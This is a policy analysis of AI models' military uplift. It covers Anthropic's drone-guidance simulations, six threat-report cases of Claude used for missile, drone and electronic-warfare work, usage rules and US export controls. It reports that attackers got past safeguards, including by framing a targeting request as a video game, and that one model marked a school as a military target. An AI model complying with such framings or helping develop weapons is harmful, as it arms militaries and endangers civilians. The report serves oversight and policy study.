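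These failures are less reassuring than they look. The models' software usually failed in the harder settings because it lost track of the vehicle in the camera image. Some drones in service have a separate tracking component, so an army with such drones would need less from the model than the test required. The scores also include the early flights of each attempt, when the model was still correcting its code. The finished program, which an army would use, may be better than the average suggests.

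A small difference between models, such as 80% against 70%, could easily be due to chance. Each model made only five separate attempts at each guidance setting, and the 12 launches within an attempt used successive versions of the same program. The difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large to be due to chance.

In the last test, the models wrote software to fly a drone to a destination when the satellite signal might be cut off or falsified, as often happens in Ukraine. With a good signal, software from every model except Sonnet 5 typically brought the drone to within a metre or two. When the signal dropped out on the final approach, Opus 5's software usually ended 15 to 20 metres away and came within five metres on about a third of flights, while the Mythos models' software ended just under 30 metres away. Kimi K3's and Sonnet 5's software kept using the bad signal and missed by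 more than 100 metres. All the models did poorly when the false signal drifted slowly enough to look genuine, and none succeeded in the hardest setting. An opponent with good jamming equipment could therefore still defeat most of the software these models wrote.

### From a score to uplift

Opus 5's guidance software hit a car moving at road speed on 47% of launches. How much an army would gain from this depends on what it would have used instead. If its only alternative was to download the free model Kimi K3, which managed 1.6%, Opus 5 would add about 45 percentage points. The difference between the two models is much smaller for dropping a payload, at 23 points for a slowly moving target and at most 17 for a stationary one. However, an army also has alternatives other than these two models, which this comparison doesn't cover.

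The third state described earlier has three guidance engineers, and its adversary has several hundred. Suppose that the third state's pilots, steering by hand, hit moving vehicles on 20% of flights, that the adversary's existing software hits on 50%, and that the new software's hit rate falls from 47% in the simulator to 35% on real drones. The 20%, 50% and 35% are invented. With the new software, the third state would get 150 more hits for every 1,000 drones it launched. The adversary would lose hits by switching, and would benefit only from whatever time its engineers saved by having the model write routine code.

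The small army's gain could also shrink or disappear. If a foreign supplier would sell it a guidance unit with a 35% hit rate, the model would save it only the price of the unit. If the army could build just 100 drones a month, the gain would be 15 hits a month. And an army with drones like Ukraine's, which automate the final approach, would already have this ability.

The large army may gain more in targeting. A hundred analysts, each reading for six hours, could assess about 240 samples of the size Anthropic used in a day. One copy of Mythos Preview, running around the clock at 11 minutes a sample, could assess about 130, so two copies would assess more than the hundred analysts, although someone would still have to check their work. A state with years of unread intercepted messages would benefit greatly. A small force without such an archive would have much less for the model to read.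 Whether a large or a small army gains more from the same score therefore depends on which resource it lacks, and evaluators cannot determine that by testing the model alone.

### What a measurement for a state with its own engineers would need

In biology, Anthropic already does something closer to measuring uplift. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. These figures are based on opinions, and there was no control group, but they at least compare people who have the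 model with people who don't, unlike the drone tests, which involved no people.

A similar exercise for weapons could be quite simple. The participants would have to be experienced guidance engineers improving an existing program, because a state with hundreds of engineers doesn't start from nothing. The organisers could randomly assign teams to work with Opus 5, with a free model such as Kimi K3, or with their usual tools and no AI. After a few weeks, they would fly each team's software on real drones against jamming and compare the hit rates and the time each team needed. Including the free model would let them separate the gain from AI in general from the gain specific to one company's product. For the small state, the organisers could repeat the trial with competent programmers who had never worked on guidance.

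A serious drawback of such a trial is that it would produce better weapon software. The organisers would have to keep the results secret and would probably need a defence ministry to host the work. They would need a ministry anyway to turn the hit rates into an estimate of military strength. Anthropic could run most of the first stage with hired engineers and a simulator. That alone would be more informative than another round of tests on models working alone.

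### How much weight the results can bear

Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces testing on hardware, and it is hard to tell whether the simulator overstates or understates how well the software would work on a real drone. Its simpler images make vehicles easier to recognise, but they also make camouflage more effective, and many real drones carry better cameras. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, needed years of driving data and still operates only in limited, carefully mapped areas. That comparison is about AI systems that would control a weapon themselves, whereas Anthropic's models only wrote the weapon's software. Even so, a program that works over an empty simulated field may fail over a real one, where an enemy is trying to defeat it.

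Anthropic describes its results as "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models worked without internet access, a library of existing solutions or a human partner. This is a good argument that a determined team could get more out of the models, but it leaves open whether success in the simulator carries over to real flights. Anthropic's evidence on that question is the actual weapons projects in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), and it uses the simulations only to show how fast the models are improving.

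The lack of a human control group is a bigger weakness, and Anthropic could have avoided it. It did not give any engineers the same brief and the same 12 flights, so nobody knows whether a student could reach 47% in an afternoon or a specialist would need a month. The claim that models are replacing scarce expertise is therefore plausible but untested for drone software.

Anthropic also designed the tasks, built the simulator and scored its own products. It had some interest in the outcome, since the same publication argues that democracies should protect their lead in AI chips, and evidence that Chinese models can help with weapons supports that position. But its own models were the most capable of helping a weapons developer in the tests, which is awkward for the company selling them. The best remedy would be for someone else to repeat the tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude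 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, so outsiders already have the kind of access this would take.

### Whether Anthropic had to run the tests

Anthropic appears to have run these tests by choice, and cites misuse it had found on its own platform as the reason. It calls developing further early-warning tests "a crucial area of work for us", but gives no date, list of models or level of danger that would require a response.

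No result triggered a capability threshold, because Anthropic's framework has none for help of this kind. Anthropic added classifiers (automatic filters) that block requests for weapons development. It later revised its usage policy to explicitly cover guidance and control software, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic also assessed Kimi K3 but has no power to restrict it, so it could take neither step for that model.

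The timing also suggests that the tests had no formal part in release decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, is dated 24 July, about seven weeks before the company published the drone results. Anthropic may have run some of the tests earlier, but its framework did not make the release depend on them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on AI targeting and the law of war, had complained in August that military decision support was not among the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. This was still true of Anthropic's framework after September.

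The drone results undermine an argument in the Opus 5 card, which describes Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offers to the public with extra safeguards. That may well be right, but Opus 5 hit the parked car on 80% of launches and Mythos 5 on 53%. An estimate of Opus 5's skill at weapon guidance based on its general ability would have been too low. A developer has to test each new model in this field to know what it can do.

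It is unclear whether Anthropic has done so for the models it has released since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated nine days before the drone results appeared, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of the high-risk fields in which Fable has additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public and restricted versions of the November model differ in the same two fields. Organisations can apply to use the restricted version for biomedical or cybersecurity work, and Anthropic will check who they are. These application programmes are not designed to identify armies that want help with drones, and Opus 5's scores show that such an army might not need the restricted version.

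No other developer seems to have published comparable tests by December 2026. The closest came from Vals, an outside evaluation company in San Francisco, which showed drone and satellite images to models from eight companies and asked them to pick out military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses to plain requests, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer relative of the model that Anthropic tested, did so in 79%. Some models that refused at first complied when the researchers told them it was a video game.

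These percentages measure willingness to mark targets, so a model that marked everything would score 100%. Vals also measured one kind of error, using satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a strike on a school in February 2026 killed more than 100 children. Opus 5.5, the successor to the best model in Anthropic's drone tests, marked the school as a military target in 69% of trials, although a wall had separated it from the neighbouring military compound for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. OpenAI's models never marked it. Anthropic's guidance test could not have exposed this fault because a human operator chooses the target before the software takes over. If an army used the same model to choose targets and guide drones, its drones might become more accurate while its choice of targets got worse.

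Vals reported that no classifier blocked any of its requests. The filters Anthropic announced in September covered weapons development, so they may not have applied to questions about images. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic said it was already preparing more safeguards, and that OpenAI said it was developing protections against misuse involving drones and drone software. Anthropic also told reporters that it was expanding its testing. Neither company's safety framework requires it to carry out these plans.

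## Weapons programmes found using Claude

Anthropic began testing its models on weapons work after finding people who were already using Claude for it. It described them in its threat report of 10 September 2026, which covers operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Software for conventional weapons was a new category of misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic describes six cases and gives each actor a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. None involved its Mythos or Fable models, so restricting access to those models would not have prevented the misuse.

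| Case | Who the actor appeared to be | What Claude did | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, missiles (GTG-87001) | A cell in the north of the country | Wrote guidance and control software for three programmes | One test firing, apparently a failure; no evidence of a working weapon |
| China, anti-torpedo system (GTG-17001) | Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | Drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for the navy; wrote parts of the control software | Finished documents; no report of a purchase |
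| Russia, drone swarm (GTG-27005) | A small freelance team with ties to a regional university | Wrote software for attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision | Tests in simulation and on real circuit boards; no report of use in combat |
| China, electronic warfare (GTG-17002) | A defence researcher linked to institutions that include the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences | Built about 16 modules for ranking air-defence targets and planning how to jam them | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
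| Russia, procurement (GTG-27006) | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Found suppliers and intermediaries; drafted enquiries and tender documents | Some orders for government or defence customers; no confirmed deliveries |
| China, intelligence (GTG-17003) | A self-described defence intelligence writer with a team of three | Collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials; effect unknown |

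The connection to an armed force is often uncertain, because an AI developer sees accounts and has to infer which force, if any, is behind them. The anti-torpedo proposal was meant for the Chinese navy, but Anthropic could not attribute the work to a specific organisation. Anthropic judged that the drone team was not a Russian state entity, but could not verify the team's claim that it had money from the defence ministry.

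The six cases also leave out military work that Anthropic put under other headings. An Iranian Claude user compiled recommendations for targeting US naval forces. A Russian espionage group that used Claude stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. The theft counts as a cyberattack, which most safety frameworks cover. If the group had instead asked Claude to write similar software, Russia's army might have gained much the same thing, but those frameworks would not have applied.

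### The missile cell in Yemen

The cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. All of them need software that keeps the vehicle stable and on course. Anthropic reports that the cell used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, "in place of human software engineers" to write this software. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write the code, one to do research and one to review the code. Claude also helped them simulate flights.

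Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but the members got round them often enough to continue, and they later test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and it reports no test of the long-range missile. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles*, which relays a Polish broadcaster's story, mentions strikes on Riyadh's airport in October that killed 14 people, but nobody had established that Claude played any part in them.

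Anthropic banned the accounts. It defines disrupting a weapons operation as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". That overstates the effect of the ban in Yemen, where the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software, and still has them. The Chinese electronic warfare researcher had also connected their software to a second model on an internal network. A ban stops further help from Claude, so its benefit depends on how early the developer notices the activity.

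It is unclear how much Claude added to the missile programmes. Anthropic published diagrams headed "Weapons development uplift" for the Yemeni cell and the Russian drone team, but these show how far the software had progressed from design to testing, not how far the actors would have got without Claude. Anthropic says that the actors already knew their hardware, and that it had a limited view of the Yemeni programme.

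The cell may also have had help from abroad. Most of the press coverage connects it with the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, by Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, draws on more than 800 missile and drone parts seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iranian equipment continues to reach the Houthis. Claude helped the cell little if Iran would have given it a finished guidance unit, but much more if seizures at sea were making deliveries unreliable, because the cell could produce the software at home.

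### Whether the Houthis count as a state

Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, notes that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi", whereas the Associated Press wrote of "Users in Houthi-held Yemen". Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială a fost folosită în Yemen pentru proiectarea de rachete ghidate*, a Romanian report based on AFP, calls a Houthi connection possible, while Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, thinks the context makes it clear. None of these reports cites evidence beyond Anthropic's description and the location.

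If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it is unclear whether the help went to a state. Volz calls the Houthis a militia, and JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* calls the cell's members terrorists. Mint's *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen* treats the case as a sign of possible misuse by "non-state armed groups". But the Houthis hold the capital, Sanaa. In October 2016 they announced a governing council and appointed a prime minister, according to RANE's *A New Threat to Red Sea Shipping* (2016).

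Yemen is a state, but who governs it is disputed, and nearly all other governments recognise the Houthis' rivals. In law, then, the Houthis are a non-state group, and they would struggle to invoke the right of self-defence that the UN Charter gives to states. But recognition has little to do with uplift. A force that holds a capital, taxes its residents and develops several missiles at once can use guidance software in much the same way as a small state's army.

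Dividing recipients into states and non-state actors would therefore misclassify the cell. A duty to assess only help to states would exclude the Houthis, even though they have the territory, launch sites and crews that make the software useful. A safety framework that assumed non-state actors were novices with few resources would aim its tests at the wrong people. It would be better to classify recipients by what they already have, such as engineers, factories and foreign suppliers, because that determines how much a model adds. For an American developer, the Houthis belong in the same category as an adversary's army.

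Anthropic classes the long-range missile as conventional and reports no chemical, biological or nuclear warhead. But governments have long restricted trade in such missiles because they can carry such warheads, so the older controls come closer to covering this programme than to covering the drone swarm.

### Help made up of ordinary requests

Claude's help to the Russian procurement manager mostly looked like office work, unlike guidance code, which looks like weapons work to anyone who sees enough of it. Anthropic describes price comparisons for about 40 items per tender, searches for suppliers in several countries, and requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. The goods included German magnetic sensors, wafers for solar cells in space and oxygen systems for aircrews. The manager also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

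Purchasing clerks at civilian firms send messages like these every day, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request seemed "individually mundane". But the manager also used Claude to help write briefings for a director, which explicitly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. Without those briefings, Anthropic would have had much less evidence.

A capability test would not have detected this. Any competent model, including free ones, can draft a request for a quote, so a threshold low enough to cover the task would cover every model on the market. The Russian defence industry saved the labour of some procurement staff, and perhaps obtained some parts it could not otherwise have bought. To assess that gain, an assessor would need to know which orders arrived and what the customers did with them, but Anthropic could not confirm who all the customers were.

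The Chinese intelligence case is harder still, because each request was ordinary and the information was public. The user asked Claude about foreign high-power microwave weapons, including an anti-drone-swarm weapon made public only days earlier. Over dozens of sessions, Claude helped identify a component and its supplier, trace who owned the suppliers, and draft briefings, one of them 23 pages long. A defence journalist or an investor might ask for all of this. Anthropic objected to the goal of copying the weapon and developing defences against it, and to the readers, who it believes were senior party, military or security officials.

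Anthropic accepts the same kind of work from governments it has approved. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026) lets Anthropic allow carefully selected government customers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but not for designing or using weapons. Anthropic could therefore permit an approved agency to prepare a briefing on a foreign microwave weapon but ban a user in China for doing the same. The distinction is defensible, but it depends on Anthropic's own political judgement about which state should gain.

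### The rules Anthropic enforced

Anthropic based its bans on its usage policy and its rule on supported regions. The May 2026 usage policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, forbids users to produce, modify or design weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". This clearly covers the Yemeni rocket. The Chinese electronic warfare software is less obvious, since jamming a radar injures nobody directly. The late November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* removes the doubt by forbidding work on software for targeting, fire control or engagement.

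Neither wording fits the procurement case well. Both forbid evading legal controls to acquire weapons, and the May version adds their precursors, but an aircrew oxygen system is neither a weapon nor a precursor. The November policy also has a general ban on breaking the law "in your jurisdiction", but a buyer in Moscow who evades European export controls may not be breaking any Russian law.

The rule on supported regions made such arguments unnecessary. Anthropic's terms bar use of its services from certain countries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, RTÉ reported. In September 2025 the company extended the rule to organisations more than 50% owned by companies from those countries, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives as one reason that such customers could build products that serve "adversarial military and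 intelligence services". Anthropic cited both this rule and the usage policy when it banned the procurement manager and the anti-torpedo designer.

The regional rule lets Anthropic close an account in Russia or China without proving anything about weapons. It therefore doesn't require anyone to assess uplift, and even a student in Moscow who asked for help with an essay would break it. The rule doesn't cover an engineer in a supported country who works for an ally's army or for an uninvolved state. The weapons ban does cover that engineer, unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise in a contract with a government.

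As written, the usage policy covers all four kinds of army, which no safety framework does. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic enforces the policy evenly. All six published cases come from China, Russia and Yemen, but Anthropic chose them for being the "most notable and novel", so defence firms in allied countries may also have used Claude to work on missiles. Anthropic could choose not to publish such a case if it found one.

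The classifiers that Anthropic announced in September also cover high-yield explosives. They work faster than bans because they can stop a request before Claude answers it, while investigators usually find a user after the user has obtained something. Anthropic published no figures on how much weapons work the classifiers catch or how often they block civilian engineers. The classifiers might have stopped more of the Yemeni cell's guidance code, but they would probably let through a request for the price of oxygen equipment.

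All of these measures are voluntary. Anthropic tells users that it "may" warn them or limit, suspend or end their access if it suspects a violation, but this does not oblige it to act. It can also change the rules, as it did with the weapons clause in 2026.

### Whether any law required Anthropic to act

Anthropic does not cite any law that required it to look for weapons work, ban the users or tell a government. It says it published the cases because "we believe we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", which expresses a moral responsibility but does not rule out a legal one.

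Sanctions are the most likely source of a duty to stop serving the Yemeni cell. In January 2024 the US government put the Houthis back on one of its terrorism lists, and American companies generally may not provide services to groups on that list. If the cell was part of the movement, Anthropic probably had to cut it off whatever the usage policy allowed. A company can face civil penalties under these sanctions even if it didn't know whom it was serving. That gives it a strong reason to check who its customers are, but doesn't require it to search their conversations for missile code. Because the prohibition depends on who the customer is, it would not require Anthropic to measure how much Claude improved the missiles.

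For the Russian and Chinese users, the answer depends on whether they or their employers were on a sanctions list, and on whether serving a model abroad counts as an export under US law. The only possible employer Anthropic names is the Academy of Military Sciences, and it reports a connection to the academy without proof of employment.

The law could require AI companies to report weapons programmes they find without requiring them to search for any. US law already takes this approach to child sexual abuse material. Online providers must report it when they find it, but they don't have to look for it. Anthropic promises in its usage policy to report such material to the authorities, but makes no similar promise in the section on weapons. Sanctions rules require companies to report some blocked property and rejected transactions, but it is unclear whether closing a Claude account would count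 as either.

Anthropic shared information about at least some of the cases. It says in the introduction to the whole report that it shared intelligence with "authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". Of the six accounts of weapons cases, only the Yemeni one mentions sharing information, with "public- and private-sector partners", which could mean an intelligence agency, a cloud company or both. In the separate Iranian naval case, Anthropic says it informed "government authorities", without naming a country. It doesn't say what it shared, when, or whether anyone acted on it.

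The vagueness matters most in the electronic warfare case. The researcher's default scenario included a command bunker, air-defence batteries and major air bases in Taiwan. Taiwan's government would presumably have wanted to know this before September, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone told it. The company's published rules don't give a threatened government a right to be informed.

### What outsiders can check

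Critics object that the public has to take Anthropic's word for all this. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an unnamed X user who complained of "more stuff that cannot be verified". The security blog mbgsec (2025) had earlier complained that Anthropic released no code, network records or other technical traces that would let outsiders investigate the Chinese hacking campaign described in its November 2025 report.

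The September 2026 report partly answers this complaint for hacking, since it lists technical indicators for some of the cases. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian espionage group's methods in July, so a second company had seen part of that operation. Anthropic lists no indicators for the weapons cases, and no outside investigator seems to have published evidence that any of the six actors used Claude. Some secrecy is justified because publishing the guidance code would help another missile cell, but that reason doesn't apply to dates, the number of accounts or the names of the agencies that Anthropic informed.

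mbgsec also doubted that Chinese state hackers would expose their work to an American company when they had plenty of Chinese models to choose from. The electronic warfare case suggests why a military researcher might. That researcher used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, presumably because Claude was better at some of the work. This would fit the drone tests Anthropic published the same day, in which its best model far outperformed a Chinese one, but the tests and the case come from the same company.

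The rest of the corroboration is indirect. Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release, but the comments Volz quotes from them are about biology. The missile parts from the Red Sea prove that the Houthis have advanced weapons, which makes a guidance programme plausible, but they don't show who wrote the software. News stories about the weapons cases add little evidence because they mostly repeat Anthropic's account.

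Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through some of the missile work and that the cell kept its simulation tools. A firm inventing a success would probably have left out such embarrassing details, so they make it more likely that the cases are real. However, they don't show that Anthropic was right about who the users were or how far they got.

Governments and UN panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes by examining hardware from the battlefield. If a panel obtained the flight computer from one of the cell's rockets, it could compare the computer's code with Anthropic's records of what Claude wrote to check whether Claude had written any of it. This would work only if Anthropic had kept those records and was willing to show them.

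## US export controls on AI models, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic could close the accounts of the weapons teams it found, but only a government can forbid every company to serve them. In the United States, that power lies mainly with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR for the Commerce Department. The department has tried twice to control AI models themselves. In January 2025, BIS issued a general rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers.

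### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. Military uplift was one reason for the rule. The preamble cites a US intelligence assessment that AI models could "enable advanced military and intelligence applications", help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The worked example that follows is about chemical and biological weapons.

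The rule added entry 4E091 to the EAR's list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. Anyone sending such weights to another country would have needed a licence unless an exception applied. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that the entry also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US controls. A Chinese company would have needed a US licence to give such a model to another company in China.

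Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside the countries under US arms embargoes. BIS would normally refuse licences for recipients headquartered in any other country. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), these other countries included Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, because US officials thought those countries' export controls on chips and computing power were inadequate. Published weights were exempt everywhere. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) notes that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if training them took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

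These controls did not restrict access to closed models through an application programming interface (API), which is how users ordinarily send them questions over the internet. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states in its conditions for approved data centres that API access is "not prohibited" and would be prohibited only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The same conditions required data-centre operators in the programme to ensure that no controlled item supported military or intelligence bodies from arms-embargoed countries, or any others that BIS named. This duty applied only to operators in the programme, who had to know who their users were but did not have to assess how much those users gained.

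### How a compute figure replaced a military judgment

In a passage that Gibson Dunn quotes, BIS called the amount of computing used in training a "reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". For military purposes, that amount was a proxy for general ability, which was itself a proxy for usefulness to an army.

The link between a model's general ability and its military usefulness is the weaker of the two, as Anthropic's drone tests later suggested. A smaller model that a defence firm had trained further on drone footage might outperform a larger general-purpose one and still fall below the threshold. Khlaaf and colleagues had already criticised the same figure in the 2023 executive order for this reason.

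BIS had practical reasons to base the control on the number of training operations. A developer can calculate the number before training ends, and an official can check it without revealing what the United States knows about foreign armies. A control based on military usefulness would have required a way to test for it, and no agreed test existed in January 2025. BIS also expected to raise the threshold over time, with advice from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy on which models 4E091 covered. Those bodies might eventually have started to test for military uses, but their task was to determine whether a model belonged in 4E091.

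The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open model came closest to a judgment about uplift, because its baseline was a model that was already freely available. But it too was based on general capability, so it could have exempted a model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at weapons guidance.

### From non-enforcement to a rule on chips

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. In practice, no exporter had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

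The entry nevertheless stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ruled on the order not to enforce the entry in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the order as itself a rule covered by the law on congressional review, and BIS had not sent it to Congress. When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in mid-2026, the only published US control on model weights was therefore one that officials had been told not to enforce.

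The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in a regulation about chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the regulation is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting computers in a third country instead of buying them. It took effect on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it has reason to know that they will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI.

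This rule does require an investigation, because exporters have to obtain the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses, the exporter is "presumed to know of a prohibited end use", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS could have written a similar presumption for companies that sell access to models, but here the exporter has to find out the customer's nationality and the quantity of computing. A Chinese missile laboratory asking a model for guidance code would need only a tiny fraction of the computing limit, though a Chinese firm's customer-service chatbot could exceed it. The only exception based on use is for systems that recommend products to shoppers and content to social media users.

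The rule can affect access to models indirectly, because it also counts computing that a data centre provides to an AI developer from elsewhere if that developer supplies models to a Chinese company. It seems not to cover models that run on computers in the United States, since those chips never leave the country. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), dated 2 December, describes the November rule as the current law. No later control on a model, and no further letter like the one Anthropic received, seems to have become public by then.

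### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after an executive order set up voluntary cooperation on new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence, without writing a rule for everyone. Under the letter, Anthropic would need a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown gives the fullest legal account, on Mondaq.

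According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy.

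Most accounts of what triggered the controls concern cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied that the method essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the warning. Officials also reportedly feared, according to a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic says nobody raised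 this with the company. None of these accounts mentions an army using either model to improve conventional weapons.

Lutnick relaxed the controls two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not change the restriction on Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

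Anthropic and the government disagreed partly about uplift. Anthropic maintains in its statement that the findings disclosed to it "provide no Mythos-specific uplift", because an attacker could get as much from other models. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach and contrasts it with one in which a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, whatever else is on the market. He thinks officials will drift towards judging capability alone because it is much easier to administer. He also makes the serious argument that a government that waits for proof of a new danger may find that the capability has already spread. In conventional weapons, judging capability alone would justify controlling nearly every strong coding model.

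### A military-intelligence power used worldwide

The letter relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

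Commerce thus already has a power against one kind of state military use, and it has used that power on an AI model. But the restriction was much wider than the risk section 744.22 covers. It applied to all foreigners, so a Canadian lawyer needed a licence on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence officer. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown accepts that the reported cyber capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person on these grounds "without precedent". An American company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Because Commerce withdrew the restrictions so soon, the court may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

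The letter was also too narrow to address the whole risk, because it did not cover the Anthropic models that the weapons teams in the September report used. A letter based on evidence of military use would probably have covered different models and applied to far fewer people.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Export controls normally apply to things that move, such as machines, files or technical knowledge. When someone in Beijing uses Claude, the weights stay on a server and only text travels. But the June letter treated remote access as a controlled "release" of the model. That contradicted the advice BIS gave industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which is still on its website. It said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.

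Congress has acted as if the older advice were right. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items, and much of the bill would be unnecessary if access to a model already counted as an export. BIS argued for the bill, but it had not passed by November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which also questions whether BIS has the authority for all of its new rule on data centres.

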